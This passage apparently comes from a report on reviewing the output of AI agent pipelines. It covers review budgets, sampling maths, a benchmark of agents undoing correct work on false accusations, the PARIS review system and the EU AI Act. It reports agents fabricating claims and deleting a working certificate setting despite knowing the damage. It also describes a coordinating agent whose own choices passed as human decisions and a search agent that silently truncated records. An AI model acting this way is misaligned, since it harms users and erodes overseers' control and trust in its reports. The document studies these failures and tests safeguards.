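Now add a handoff check that removes 75% of the fabrications, which leaves 12.5 faulty documents on average. The reviewers spend 30 minutes each, with the sources open, on the 200 documents that look riskiest. If these include 60% of the remaining faulty documents and the reviewers catch 80% of those, the number released is

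12.5 − (12.5 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 6.5

The plan can also fail. If the handoff check removes only 20% of the fabrications, 40 faulty documents remain. If the risk ranking is no better than chance, the 200 selected documents include only 20% of them, and the number released is

40 − (40 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 33.6

That is hardly better than reading everything for six minutes with no handoff check. The table shows how many faulty documents are released under other combinations of the same assumptions.

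| Share removed by the handoff check | All documents, 6 minutes each | 200 documents, good ranking | 200 documents, ranking by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 26 | 42 |
| 20% | 28 | 20.8 | 33.6 |
| 75% | 8.75 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the handoff check. If it removes 75% of the fabrications, even a hurried review of every document leaves only 8.75 faulty ones. Concentrating the review on 200 documents lowers that number slightly if the ranking is good and raises it if the ranking is useless.

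Careful reading of a selection beats quick reading of everything only if

r × d > 0.3

where r is the share of faulty documents that are in the selection and d is the share of those that reviewers catch. If d is 80%, the 200 documents have to include more than 37.5% of the faulty ones, nearly twice what chance would give. If r is 60%, reviewers have to catch more than half. They may do worse than the assumed 80%, because the errors that pass a handoff check tend to be the hard ones.

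An organisation can rank documents by observable features, such as claims without a source or figures that changed after the first handoff. It should also consider how much harm an error could do. The example counts all faults equally, but a wrong date in an internal note matters less than a false endorsement in an email to a charity.

### What a random sample can find

Under this plan, nobody reads the other 800 documents. A random sample of them can show whether the handoff check and the ranking work as well as assumed. If a share p of the documents is faulty and a reviewer draws n of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty document is

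1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of documents contain a fault, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty document (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 300. The reviewer also has to recognise the fault. The chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 falls to 55% if the reviewer catches 80% of faults, and to 26% if the reviewer catches 30%.

A clean sample doesn't rule out faults in the rest of the batch. Even if the reviewer never misses a fault, a sample of 100 documents would still come up clean about one time in 20 when almost 3% of documents are faulty. In a batch of 1,000, that rate would mean nearly 30 faulty documents.

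Sampling works for faults that recur, but a fault in only one of 1,000 items has a 10% chance of being in a sample of 100. If that item is a code change with hidden malware, the reviewer will probably never see it, so anything that could do serious damage on its own needs individual review.

In the budget example, the 800 unread documents include five faulty ones if the plan works and 32 if it fails. Checking a random 20 of them for 30 minutes each takes ten hours, a tenth of the budget. After four batches, reviewers who catch 80% of faults would have found 0.4 on average if the plan works and about 2.6 if it fails. The organisation would learn little from one batch, but after several it would have a fair idea of whether the plan is working.

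The sample has to cover the whole period, because behaviour can change. In the AI Village's puzzle-game campaign, most agents began making false claims only after several emails. For each fault found, Wu recommends recording how long it went unnoticed and who noticed it. Over time, these records show at which review points reviewers find faults.

### When the reviewer is wrong

Every review point also produces objections to correct work. Many of these only waste time. If the handoff check in the budget example wrongly flagged 2% of the 950 sound documents, and reviewers needed half an hour to clear each one, they would lose 9.5 hours. At 20%, they would lose 95 hours, almost the entire budget.

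A wrong objection does more harm if an agent acts on it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this on 365 tasks. In each scored run, the agent had inherited or just completed verifiably correct work, and was then falsely told that this work had caused a problem. The files contained evidence in favour of the work, but the agent could not access the facts that would have settled the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

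In one task, a manager blames a website's certificate setting for a fault and asks the agent to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the setting even though it recognised that no replacement certificate was available and that the deletion would disable secure connections to the site.

Of 14 models running in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in the smallest share of runs (12.5%) and MiniMax-M2.7 in the largest (60.06%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2%. A program measured the damage by replaying later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, and counting the failures, so the figures don't depend on an AI judge. The strongest models did less damage overall, but in most of the runs where they damaged correct work, they had first found the evidence supporting that work.

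Accusations from people in authority led to more harm than other kinds of pressure, and human reviewers usually have authority. A reviewer who looks at the wrong year in Boeing's filing could get an agent to replace a correct figure with a false one, and the new figure would appear to have human approval.

Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards with two of the models:

| Safeguard | Runs with damage to correct work |
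|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| An instruction to require new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13% |
| A block on destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 12% |
| The same block, switched on only when the agent appears to be giving in | 11% |

Every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all objections would have scored perfectly. The results don't show how many justified corrections these safeguards would prevent. Mao and colleagues suggest extending the test to justified accusations.

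For now, it is sensible to hold objections to the same standard as claims. The reviewer names the page that contradicts the draft, and the agent can ask for it if the reviewer doesn't. The organisation keeps the old version until someone has confirmed the correction, and the corrected text goes through the fact check again. This adds a few minutes to each objection, for good reviewers as well as careless ones.

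### Human decisions in PARIS

PARIS, a system by Cruz and colleagues, drafts systematic literature reviews, which search for and select studies according to explicit rules. A coordinating agent, the conductor, starts 15 specialised agents in turn and checks that each has written its expected file before starting the next. The pipeline stops for a researcher at three points. Cruz and colleagues ran it twice and then examined the records.

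| Human decision | Review of chatbots in university education | Review of AI tools for literature reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Which borderline studies to include | The researcher told the conductor to decide, and it settled all 72 | The researcher excluded all seven, against the AI's recommendation in three cases |
| Whether the collection of studies is adequate | The researcher asked for improvements | The run continued without a further search |
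| Whether to approve the outline | Approved as proposed | Marked as approved, with no decision in the log |

The decision about the collection was useful in the first run. A quality report showed that only one of the 79 selected studies dated from before 2023. After the researcher asked for improvements, the final collection of 100 studies included 19 from before 2023.

A human review point can easily disappear, as happened with the decisions about borderline studies. The conductor wrote its own rule for including studies and departed from the screening agent's recommendation in 15 of the 72 cases. The log contains the delegation and a reason for each choice, but the software treated the conductor's choices like human decisions. Cruz and colleagues propose that the pipeline continue only when it finds an approval file written by a person. The file would record who decided, although a person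 could still sign it without reading what they were approving.

Borderline cases were also a small part of the selection. In the first run, the screening agent alone decided on the other 316 of 388 records, so no person would have seen a confident mistake at this stage.

All three decisions come after the search for studies and before the draft. In the second run, the search agent saved only the first five or six results of most queries to the main database, and replaced the studies' abstracts with one-sentence paraphrases. Later agents selected and analysed studies from these records. The conductor's check passed because the file existed. A program that compared the number of saved records with the number of search results and measured the length of the abstracts could have caught both problems at the first handoff.

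There is no fourth decision between the finished draft and the export, although Cruz and colleagues state that an expert must verify every claim and citation before using the text. In the second run, four files gave different numbers of included studies (114, 117, 123 and 125). The AI reviewer missed the discrepancy and recommended acceptance with minor revisions.

Nobody has tested whether the three points are the right ones. Members of the team carried out both runs and did not compare the results with reviews done by people or with a version of PARIS that stops at different points. The only assessment of the manuscripts came from an AI reviewer of the same model family as the agents that wrote them. According to Cruz and colleagues, a similar system, meta-pipe, has five mandatory human decisions and also lacks validation data.

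### Human review in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. To the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
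- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

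These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Most of the pipelines in the six cases would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

Article 50(4) is closer to their work and has applied since 2 August 2026. An organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose this. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the publication. (There is a separate exception for uses that the law authorises in criminal investigations.)

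The article does not specify what the reviewer has to check, so a review for style alone might arguably satisfy it. The text would then appear without a label that could make readers more careful. An organisation that relies on the exemption should therefore record who reviewed the text, which version they approved and which claims they checked against a source.
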